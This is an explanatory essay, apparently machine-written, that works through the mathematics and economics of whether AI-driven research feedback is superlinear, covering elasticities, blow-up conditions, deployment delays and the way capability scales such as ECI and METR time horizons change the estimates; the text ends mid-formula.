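# Is AI research feedback superlinear? Testing for it with capability and investment data

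## AI research feedback and what superlinear means

Artificial intelligence (AI) research feedback is the loop in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

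The early stages of such a loop are now common practice at the companies that build the most advanced models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August 2026, AI also did 26% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. This second measure relies partly on Claude's own judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how people and AI systems carry them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. None of the work reached the top grade, at which AI needs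 no human.

In the loop Chan and colleagues describe, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce by doing more of the tasks, faster and to a higher standard. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Older technologies have similar loops (better chips run better chip-design software), but people still do most of the work of developing each new generation. The software loop is also quick, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

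A loop need not speed up, though, even if AI does all of the work. If each generation of AI doubles the pace at which researchers can try ideas, but the next improvement takes four times as many tries to find, progress slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) challenges Good's "unquestionably" on the grounds that full automation does not guarantee an explosion if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short. By the paper's rough calculation, the present loop is getting stronger but is still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. Acceleration therefore depends on how strongly improvement feeds back into further improvement, and describing that strength requires some definitions.

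### Level, speed, growth rate and elasticity

Capability, written I, measures how much AI systems can do on a stated scale. The scale might be a benchmark index or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The speed of improvement, dI/dt, is how many points capability gains per year. The growth rate is the speed divided by I. A system at 100 points that gains 10 points a year has a speed of 10 points a year and a growth rate of 10% a year.

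The feedback elasticity, p, is the percentage change in the speed that goes with a 1% rise in the level. If the system above moves from 100 to 101 points and its speed rises from 10 to 10.1, the speed has risen by 1%, so the elasticity is one and the growth rate stays at 10%. If the speed rises to 10.2 instead, the elasticity is two and the growth rate rises to about 10.1%. If it rises to 10.05, the elasticity is one half and the growth rate falls to 9.95%.

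Feedback is superlinear when the elasticity is above one while outside inputs stay fixed, so the growth rate rises as the level rises. This is stricter than "progress is getting faster" in the everyday sense. In the example with an elasticity of one half, the system gains more points each year than the year before, but the feedback is still sublinear.

The proviso about outside inputs matters just as much. If a company doubles its research staff while its models improve, the speed will rise for both reasons, and only the part that comes from the better models counts as feedback. Cunningham and colleagues include the same proviso in their definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which has to happen without growth in human labour, training compute (the computation used to train a model) or other outside inputs.

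An elasticity also has a geometric reading. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so if one plots the speed against the level on such axes, the steepness of the curve at any point is the elasticity there:

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

A slope of one means that speed and level rise in proportion.

### The power-law growth equation

The simplest model of a loop keeps the elasticity constant:

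dI/dt = a·I^p

Here a is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and outside inputs are part of it. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(dI/dt) = log a + p·log I, a straight line with slope p. To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^p and integrate. Starting from I = 1 with a = 1, and for any p other than one, the result is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)·t]^(1/(1 − p))

For p = 0.5 this is (1 + t/2)², a quadratic curve. For p = 1 the integral is a logarithm instead, so the solution is the exponential e^t. For p = 1.5 the solution is (1 − t/2)^−2. The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 2, so capability becomes infinite then.

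| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The three curves are hard to tell apart early on, so p is hard to estimate from a short record. At t = 0.5, the superlinear path is only 8% above the exponential one.

Under the power law, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it. With p = 0.5 that factor is 1.41, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1 all doublings take the same time. Chan and colleagues work through a case with p = 1.39, where the factor is about 0.76. If the first doubling takes ten months, the next three take about 7.6, 5.8 and 4.4 months. The infinite series of doublings adds up to about 42 months, which is why capability in the model reaches infinity at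 a finite date.

Nobody needs to take that infinity literally. Ord is unsure whether anyone working in the field expects it to happen, and treats the date as a point before which some unmodelled limit must take over. (Readers who go to Ord's paper should know that it writes the exponent p as r, a letter that most of this literature uses for something else, explained below.)

### The research production function

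The power law relates capability's growth directly to its current level, without explaining how one affects the other. Economists of innovation model that process with a research production function, a formula for how much progress a given amount of research yields. Most work on AI uses a version based on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones.

It tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its original training task fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.

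The other ingredient is research effort, R, which combines researchers, the compute they use for experiments and the labour of AI systems into one input. The function is

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1%. The usual reason for a λ below one is that people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent β captures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones are found. If β is one, a constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so A's growth rate steadily falls.

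With effort fixed, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 − β, which is below one whenever β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues report that this elasticity is well below one in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required ever more research. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one when there is no other feedback. Superlinear feedback in AI therefore depends on increases in A causing R to rise.

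Dividing the production function by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So in the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r. If research effort grows by 10% a year, it sustains efficiency growth of 20% a year when r = 2, but only 5% when r = 0.5.

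Now let AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A, say R = k·A. Putting that into the production function gives

dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law again, for efficiency instead of capability, with p = 1 + λ − β. Since λ equals r·β, the exponent can also take the form

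p = 1 + β(r − 1)

If β is positive, p is above one exactly when r is above one. This is because 1% more efficiency supplies 1% more research effort, which in the long run yields r% more efficiency, so the loop strengthens if r is above one.

p is above one exactly when r is, but the two numbers generally differ. In the case with p = 1.39, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of uncertain historical estimates. r is also 1.39 in this case, but only because β is so close to one. With the same r and a β of 0.5, p would be about 1.2, and each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether p is above or below one under full automation, but not how sharply progress would accelerate.

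The step from A to R is important to the argument and is its weakest part. R is naturally proportional to A if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, since greater efficiency allows more of them to run. But existing estimates measure training efficiency, and gains there produce more capable systems rather than more of them. To keep R proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers scales linearly with those gains, which they call potentially questionable. They also leave out the compute that experiments need, and a fixed stock of chips would not supply growing amounts of it.

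The equivalence between p and r holds only under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues handle the general case by multiplying r by two further elasticities, that of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency and that of research effort with respect to capability. The feedback is superlinear only if the product exceeds one. If 1% more efficiency raises research effort by only 0.5%, because humans and experiments still limit the work, then r must be above two. With the partial automation that AI companies report today, r could therefore be somewhat above one without the loop yet accelerating by itself.

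### A proposal to test the exponent directly

One could try to measure p directly from the record of capability, without a production function. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, November 2025) proposes doing this with series that companies already log, such as benchmark scores, power use and data bandwidth. The procedure calculates the speed of improvement between repeated measurements of capability, then fits the slope of log speed against log capability within a moving window of dates. It then checks whether that slope exceeds one by more than noise could plausibly explain. The paper does not apply the test to any data. Its case studies are stylised growth equations with assumed exponents, solved by hand, so it has no finding about whether p is above one.

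The null hypothesis is the claim that a tester rejects only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. Here, it is that p is at most one. The standard error of an estimate is how far noise typically moves it from the true value. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the tester accepts in advance, often 5%. A false alarm here means concluding that feedback is superlinear when p is exactly one.

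To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, assuming well-behaved noise, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above one. An estimated slope of 1.39 is high enough if the standard error is 0.2, which puts the threshold at about 1.33, but not if it is 0.3, which raises the threshold to about 1.49. Failing to reject in the second case would not be evidence that feedback is sublinear, because such an imprecise estimate fits a true value of 1.8 about as well as a value of one.

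## What an elasticity above one implies about future growth

Suppose a tester ran the procedure that Jafari and colleagues propose and found, with outside inputs fixed, an elasticity of 1.4 over the past two years. This would imply that the growth rate rose over that period, but not that it will keep rising or that capability will blow up, meaning reach infinity at a finite date in the model.

Ord gives a simple example in which the growth rate rises forever without a blow-up. A measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. After t months it is about e^(0.05t²) times its starting level, which becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

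The growth rate can also rise for a while and then stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities change as AI improves, so acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may not last. If AI systems speed up coding but cannot choose good research directions, human judgment increasingly limits the pace of research, and each further gain in capability adds less to progress. A shortage of experimental compute or data could have the same effect.

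The power law hides these possibilities because its p never changes. Other growth equations behave differently.

### The blow-up theorem and the Osgood condition

Jafari and colleagues state a condition that guarantees blow-up. Above some level of capability, the speed dI/dt must always be at least a·I^p, where a is positive and p is a fixed number above one. If capability is already in that range at the start, it reaches infinity within

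T ≤ I(0)^(1 − p) / (a·(p − 1))

The proof is by comparison with the solution of the power-law equation, which goes to infinity at exactly this time. Capability starts at the same level and always improves at least as fast, so it must go to infinity no later.

The bound equals 1/(g₀·(p − 1)), where g₀ = a·I(0)^(p − 1) is the initial growth rate on the power-law path. If the initial continuous growth rate is 100% a year, the bound is two years for p = 1.5, ten years for p = 1.1 and a hundred years for p = 1.01. A small error in p therefore changes the bound a lot when p is close to one.

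*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the time to blow-up when the returns to research, r, are uncertain. It starts from a growth rate that would double algorithmic efficiency every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, and uses a distribution for r that matches a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 from an earlier estimate. If r is above one, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The mean time is infinite because values of r barely above one produce such long waits. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast.

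A bigger difficulty is that the theorem's condition must "always" hold, including at levels of capability that no AI system has reached. In terms of elasticity, Jafari and colleagues require p to stay at or above 1 + δ from some level onwards, for some fixed positive δ. An elasticity that stays above one but converges to it does not meet this condition.

To find out what happens in such cases, one can add up the time that the climb takes. If the speed depends only on the level, so that dI/dt = f(I) with f always positive, then capability needs a time of dI/f(I) to rise by a small amount dI. The time from the starting level I₀ to infinity is

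t* = ∫ dI/f(I), from I₀ to infinity

Capability blows up at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite at every date. For f(I) = I^1.5 and a start at I = 1, the integral is 2, which is the blow-up date in the earlier table. For f(I) = I, the integral up to level I is the natural logarithm log I, which grows without limit, so exponential growth never blows up.

Jafari and colleagues use the infinite case as a safety condition, which mathematicians call the Osgood condition. If the speed never exceeds a(t)·φ(I), where a(t) stays bounded over any finite period and the integral of 1/φ is infinite, then blow-up is impossible.

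### Two cases in which the elasticity tends to one

Consider the equation dI/dt = I·log I, starting above I = 1. The growth rate is log I, so it rises without limit as capability rises. By the definition of p, the elasticity is

p = 1 + 1/log I

This elasticity is above one at every level. To solve the equation, we can set u = log I. Then du/dt is the growth rate of I, which equals log I, so du/dt = u. This means u grows exponentially and I grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but stays finite at every finite time.

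If the logarithm is squared, so that dI/dt = I·(log I)², the elasticity becomes 1 + 2/log I, which also falls towards one. This time du/dt = u², where u = log I, and the solution u = u₀/(1 − u₀·t) reaches infinity at t = 1/u₀.

The table starts both paths at I = 2.72 (the number e), where each has a growth rate of one per unit of time.

| Level I | p for I·log I | Time to reach I | p for I·(log I)² | Time to reach I |
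|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 1.87 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.93 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 1 million | 1.07 | 2.63 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 1 trillion | 1.04 | 3.32 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| infinite | tends to 1 | never | tends to 1 | 1 |

The elasticity is 1.14 at a level of 1,000 on the path that never blows up and at a level of one million on the path that does. Even an exact measurement of 1.14 would therefore not be enough to tell which path AI was on. Ord suggests also watching how the elasticity changes. A steady fall would be evidence against a power law, but it would not distinguish these two paths, because the elasticity falls on both.

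Ord explains that blow-up depends on f over its whole range, and slow growth at some levels can be offset by faster growth at others. Without strong assumptions about the form of f, no measurement over a finite range can show whether blow-up will occur. Ord still counts an elasticity above one as limited evidence for blow-up.

Growth without a blow-up can also be fast enough to worry about. On the I·log I path, capability reaches a trillion at t = 3.32, when an exponential with the same initial growth rate would have reached 75.

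Ord suggests that the I·log I equation could arise in practice if each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another's work. But the equation falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and blow-up. Multiplying I by any positive power of I, however small, instead of by log I causes a blow-up, and if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could fall below exponential. Ord treats the case as more than a footnote because research feedback is not instantaneous.

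### The time around the loop

In a differential equation such as dI/dt = f(I), each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a person or AI system must first find the improvement, build it into a new model and deploy that model. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

Suppose capability, I, improves at a speed of I², so that the elasticity is two. In continuous time, capability that starts at 1 goes to infinity at t = 1. If the improvements instead arrive in rounds, one per unit of time, and each adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. However steeply the speed rises with capability, capability stays finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

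Blow-up therefore takes infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the total stays finite. If the rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, but if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. Ord proves that capability blows up exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one. If each round takes half as long as the last, adding one point per round is enough, so the improvements don't need to get larger.

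Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In the model, AI systems develop faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the doubling times are 2 + 1 + 1/2 + …, which add up to four years, when chip speed in the model becomes infinite.

Doubling time can shrink towards zero without growth becoming infinite in finite time. This happens in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and so on, if each round takes one unit of time, because the value is still finite after any number of rounds.

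Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, take decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software around the model) in seconds, but scaffolds are a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains would probably run out if the model stayed the same. This view rests on engineering judgement rather than measurement, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

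A minimum generation time also limits how long the growth rate can keep rising. Suppose each round improves capability by 20%, and the time per round falls from twelve months to a minimum of one. Capability grows by 20% a year at first and almost ninefold a year once rounds take one month. The elasticity is above one while the rounds are getting shorter, then returns to one, and growth is exponential from then on.

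### A fixed delay and the elasticity it produces

Li and colleagues, who also derive limits on how early an observer could detect acceleration, put a delay directly into the research production function:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1 − β)·(k·A(t − D))^λ

Deployment takes time D, so the AI workforce depends on algorithmic efficiency as it was D earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current efficiency. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay above zero prevents blow-up, whatever the value of r.

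The proof substitutes B = A^β into the equation, which gives dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on earlier values of B, which are known and finite, so B stays finite. The same argument then applies to each later period in turn.

Growth is still very fast if r is above one. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r during each delay. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. If A were 100 at some late date, it would be about 10,000 after 6.4 months and 100 million after another 6.4 months.

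The elasticity that a tester would measure on this path follows from the same equation. Take logarithms, differentiate, and write g for the growth rate of A:

p = 1 − β + λ·g(t − D)/g(t)

If growth has been steady, the present growth rate equals the rate one delay ago, and p = 1 + λ − β, the same as without a delay. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as in the earlier case from Chan and colleagues, p is 1.39. Once growth speeds up, the past rate is lower than the present one, and p falls. It is 1.16 if the growth rate is 20% higher than it was one delay ago, and 1.07 if it is 30% higher. In the long run the growth rate rises by the factor r during each delay, so the λ term becomes λ/r, which equals β and leaves p = 1.

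If the path starts from steady exponential growth, p approaches one from above. The measured elasticity could then be above one at every date, and the growth rate would keep rising, but no variable would reach infinity in finite time. Because β is constant throughout, the fall in p would not mean that ideas had become harder to find at a faster rate.

The theorem requires all AI labour to pass through the delay. Li and colleagues note that it does not cover systems with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. It also does not cover a shrinking delay, and Ord finds that blow-up becomes possible again if the delay goes to zero quickly enough.

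### Whether the growth rate keeps rising

Delays can prevent a blow-up even if the growth rate keeps rising. Whether the rate keeps rising depends on how the feedback changes as AI does more of the research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so more work on one cannot fully replace missing work on another.

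Each kind of progress has its own return. The efficiency return is the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times that the upper limit on research set by the human-only tasks doubles. Tadepalli proves that in the long run the elasticity tends to

p = 1 + β·(r* − 1)

where r* is the smaller of the two returns. This is the formula for full automation with r* in place of r, although some tasks always remain for humans in this model. Lasting acceleration requires both returns to be above one.

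If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the pace of research is limited by how fast humans do theirs. When capability improves quickly without similar gains in efficiency, the AI workforce does not grow, because the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

In this model, an elasticity above one today doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Once AI can do most of the tasks, the elasticity depends on roughly a weighted average of the two returns, and the weight gradually shifts to the smaller one. Suppose β = 1, the efficiency return is 0.8 and the capability return is 2. With equal weights, p is about 1.4 and progress accelerates, but p eventually falls to 0.8 and progress slows down.

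When both returns are above one, p settles at a fixed value above one, so the model also diverges in finite time. This part of the result is less robust because the model assumes no delay between an improvement and its use.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does include a delay, and asks whether a small extra gain in capability grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. The answer depends on a "recursive reproduction number", much like the number of new infections that each case causes in an epidemic:

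R_AI = χ·a/σ

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that increase left after testing, integration and deployment. The same gain also uses up easy ideas, and σ is the percentage by which this lowers research productivity. If R_AI is above one, small gains grow from cycle to cycle. If AI does all the research and the exponents are constant, χ·a equals λ and σ equals β, so R_AI equals the returns to research, r.

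In Burtsev's basic model, more money or compute speeds up progress without changing R_AI, so fast progress is not evidence that R_AI is above one. The cycle length, τ, limits the growth rate of an extra gain to log(R_AI)/τ, the same expression that Li and colleagues find for the long-run growth of log A. With R_AI = 1.386 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least about 13 months to double.

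R_AI can rise above one temporarily. Burtsev assumes that a research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets harder as capability approaches it. In one scenario, R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and falls back to one when capability has covered 30% of the distance to the limit. Capability still gets halfway to the limit in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. A new paradigm could raise the limit and start another period with R_AI above one. Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour, so these times are not predictions.

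An industry's elasticity can be above one even when each company's own elasticity is below one. Suppose two companies each have an elasticity of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Their combined elasticity is 1.1, but a test that uses data from only one company could miss this.

### Ceilings on power and bandwidth

Jafari and colleagues turn the physical limits of data centres into an upper bound on the speed of improvement:

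dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

The factor φ(t) is the most the hardware can contribute per second, as determined by whichever is scarcest: usable power, memory bandwidth or input–output bandwidth. The factor Φ(I) describes how much more capability the same processing yields when capability is already higher.

The theorem rules out blow-up under a fixed power supply only if Φ meets the Osgood condition. Φ meets it if Φ(I) is proportional to I. If Φ(I) is I^1.5, the bound allows blow-up even with constant power, because each unit of processing becomes more valuable so quickly as I grows. A cap on power or bandwidth therefore does not settle how strongly capability feeds back into progress.

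Limited infrastructure can also slow the use of AI without weakening the feedback. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of data centres delays the deployment of more capable systems but leaves R_AI unchanged at a given level of capability. A shortage of compute could also lower R_AI if it made AI less useful for research.

A ceiling on capability itself rules out blow-up. Ord lists possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and notes that progress could stall well below the limits of intelligence. But such a ceiling may be hard to detect in advance. If dI/dt = I^1.5·(1 − I/K), where K is the ceiling, the elasticity is still 1.49 when capability is at 1% of the ceiling and 1.39 at 10%, and it falls to one only when capability reaches a third of the ceiling.

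## How the capability scale changes the elasticity

The elasticity p compares percentage changes, so its value depends on the capability scale. Two testers could study the same models and release dates but measure capability on different indices, and find p = 0 and p = 1 without either making an arithmetic error.

A percentage change only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero, which statisticians call a ratio scale. Length has such a zero, so an object that doubles in length in metres also doubles in feet. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, where equal differences represent equal changes in temperature but ratios mean nothing, because the zero is a convention. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is a 100% increase in Celsius but a 36% increase in Fahrenheit, from 50°F to 68°F.

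The speed of improvement, dI/dt, is calculated from differences in capability, so it is zero when capability stands still, wherever the scale puts its zero. But p also depends on the percentage change in the level of capability, which is only meaningful on a ratio scale.

### What the main series measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

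1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To get from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the benchmark ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. The scale's zero and unit therefore have to be chosen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, sets the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to zero, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now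 sets the two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5 is 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the older scale and 15% above it on the newer one, mostly because the zero has moved.

ECI is an interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, has a more concrete unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each system's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance is one half, which is about four minutes for GPT-4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that this number describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI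 works on it.

Time has a true zero, so the time horizon is formally a ratio scale. The choice of a 50% success rate may not matter much for p. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that fraction is the same for all models, both horizons grow by the same percentages and give the same elasticity.

Benchmark loss measures a model's error, for example in predicting the next word of a text. It falls as models improve, so a tester has to convert it into an index that rises, and there are several ways to do so.

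Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is a ratio scale, with a true zero and a physical unit, operations. But it rises when a company buys more chips as well as when research succeeds, so its elasticity does not isolate research feedback. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is also a ratio scale, and it excludes chip purchases.

### Changing the scale

Jafari and colleagues argue that the choice of scale does not affect their test. They treat an index I as equivalent to aI + b, for any positive a and any b. They also state that p does not depend on the benchmark weights or on "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses", which is any change of scale that preserves their order.

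Their claim is right about blow-up under aI + b, since the new index reaches infinity at the same date as the old one. It is also right about p if the index is only multiplied by a, because the speed and the level then change by the same factor and percentage changes stay the same. So it makes no difference whether a tester states time horizons in minutes or hours.

Adding a constant does change p. Let J = I + b. The speed is the same for J as for I, but a 1% rise in I is a rise of only I/(I + b) per cent in J. The elasticity for J is therefore

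p_J = p·(1 + b/I)

Under exponential growth, where p = 1, adding a constant b to the index I changes the elasticity from 1 to 1 + b/I. If the original index is at 100 and grows by 10% a year, adding 50 points to every value makes the elasticity 1.5. The growth rate on the new scale is 10/150, or 6.7%, and it rises to 20/250, or 8%, once the original index reaches 200. Subtracting 50 points instead makes the elasticity 0.5. Exponential growth can therefore look superlinear or sublinear depending only on where the scale's zero is. The effect shrinks as I becomes large compared with b, but the elasticity stays above one at every date if b is positive.

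Raising the index to a power is less harmful. Let J = I^m, with m positive. The growth rate of J is m times that of I, so the two growth rates rise and fall together. For I, the elasticity of the growth rate is p − 1, because the growth rate is the speed divided by the level. A 1% rise in J takes a rise of only 1/m per cent in I, so for J this elasticity is (p − 1)/m, and

p_J = 1 + (p − 1)/m

Raising the capability index to a positive power m divides p − 1 by m, where p is the elasticity, so p stays on the same side of one but moves closer to it or further away. If p is 1.39, squaring the index lowers p to about 1.20, and taking the square root raises it to 1.78. The standard error is also divided by m, so testing whether p differs from one gives the same result. Under a power law, the blow-up date also stays the same, because the initial growth rate is multiplied by m while p − 1 is divided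 by m.

Logarithms move the threshold itself. If J = log I, then the speed of J is the growth rate of I. Exponential growth of I is steady growth of J, so p_J = 0. If I follows a power law, then

p_J = (p − 1)·log I

With p = 1.39, J's elasticity stays below one until I reaches about 13, even though the feedback measured on I is superlinear throughout. To test whether I is growing faster than exponentially, a tester using a logarithmic index has to compare the elasticity with zero rather than one.

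The same loss data can give different values of p, depending on the capability index. Suppose the part of a model's loss that research can still remove (its excess loss) halves every year. If the index is the reciprocal of the excess loss, it doubles every year and p = 1. If the index is minus the logarithm of the excess loss, it rises by the same amount every year and p = 0. If the index is the total fall in loss since the start, each year adds half as much as the last, so p is −1 after one year and −3 after two. All three indices are strictly monotone rescalings of the same loss, so they rank models in the same order.

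The benchmarks' weights in the index also affect p. If one benchmark adds a point a year to the index and another's contribution doubles every year, p is 0 with all the weight on the first and 1 with all the weight on the second.

Jafari and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity with a "canonical" index. For each benchmark, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the loss to the lowest achievable loss. They average these logarithms, reverse the sign so the index rises as losses fall, and shift the result to zero at a reference date. Zero has no logarithm, so p is undefined at that date. If capability has been improving, the index is negative at earlier dates and has no logarithm there either.

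If a capability index is set to zero at a reference date, the elasticity p at later dates depends on which reference date the tester chose. For example, suppose an index starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the tester subtracts 1 so that it starts at zero. The elasticity is then 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It appears to climb towards one, even though the original index grows at a constant rate.

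The paper recommends estimating p from two separate sets of benchmarks and checking that the results agree. This could show that a result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it would not detect an error from a logarithm or reference date that both sets share.

### Steady gains on the Epoch index

The highest ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The speed is constant, so p = 0 on the raw index. If capability is measured as exp(ECI) instead, the same progress is exponential growth and p = 1.

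exp(ECI) grows by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, each year. The factor is this large because of the size Epoch AI chose for an ECI point. If each point were ten times larger, the annual factor would be about four, and p would still be one.

The elasticity can also be below one on the raw index but above one on exp(ECI). The elasticity on exp(ECI) is 1 + p/ECI, where p is the elasticity on the raw index, so it is above one whenever the number of points gained per year is rising. At an ECI of 160, a raw elasticity of 0.8 corresponds to 1.005 on the exponential scale, so the same data would show sublinear feedback on the raw index and superlinear feedback on the exponential.

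A good technical reason to prefer the exponential is that shifting or stretching ECI can't move the elasticity across one. Adding a constant to ECI multiplies exp(ECI) by a constant, and stretching ECI raises exp(ECI) to a power. Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 therefore no longer affects the answer. But this doesn't show that a point of ECI corresponds to the same percentage improvement in anything outside the index. A different curve fitted to the same benchmark scores could space the models differently.

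The time horizon offers some support for the exponential. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability scores, which account for 85% of its variation (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held everywhere, the time horizon would be proportional to exp(ECI) raised to the power 0.14. The elasticity p would then exceed one on both indices or on neither, but its size would differ. For example, an elasticity of 1.5 on the time horizon would be only 1.07 on exp(ECI).

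The relationship is unlikely to hold everywhere, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks get little harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

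This could distort an estimate of p. If an AI developer's models improved steadily in underlying ability, their time horizon would grow faster when it entered the easy range and slow down when it left. A tester would find an elasticity above one and then below one, even if the feedback had never changed. The difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian estimate can't replace the time horizon in the test, because its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of ECI.

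### What could justify one scale

A natural capability scale for studying research feedback is one proportional to the number of effective researchers that AI can supply on a fixed stock of chips, because the loop that Chan and colleagues describe works by enlarging this workforce. On this scale, doubling capability means doubling the workforce.

Cunningham and colleagues show how one might build this scale. They write the number of effective AI researchers as

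N = K·C^γ

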